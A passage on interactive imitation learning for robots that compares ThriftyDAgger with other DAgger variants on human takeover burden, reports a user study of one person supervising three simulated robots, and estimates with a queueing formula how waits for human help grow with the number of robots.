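where *C* is the number of takeovers, *L* is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and *I* is the number of actions per takeover. If switching took no time, ThriftyDAgger's burden in the ring task would be slightly higher than SafeDAgger's, at 21.3 against 19.5. If each switch costs as much time as ten actions, the figures become 34.8 and 59.5. Fewer, longer takeovers are then clearly better.

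In a user study of ThriftyDAgger, ten people supervised three simulated robots at once while playing a card-matching game. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 5.1 for both LazyDAgger and HG-DAgger. The participants found 33 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger and 21 with LazyDAgger. With HG-DAgger, they didn't play because they had to watch all three robots. This suggests that a monitor can time interventions better than a person who is watching several robots.

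A person asked for help takes seconds or minutes to respond, which is too slow for a moving arm, so the robot first has to reach a state it can hold while it waits.

The wait for a person's help grows quickly with the number of robots. Suppose each robot asks for help three times an hour and each request takes a minute on average. Ten robots keep one person busy half the time. If requests come at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about one minute. With 16 robots, the person is busy 80% of the time and the average wait is about four minutes. The real waits would be somewhat shorter, because a robot that is already waiting makes no new requests. False alarms add requests to the same queue, so an alarm threshold that is too low on one robot delays help for all the others.
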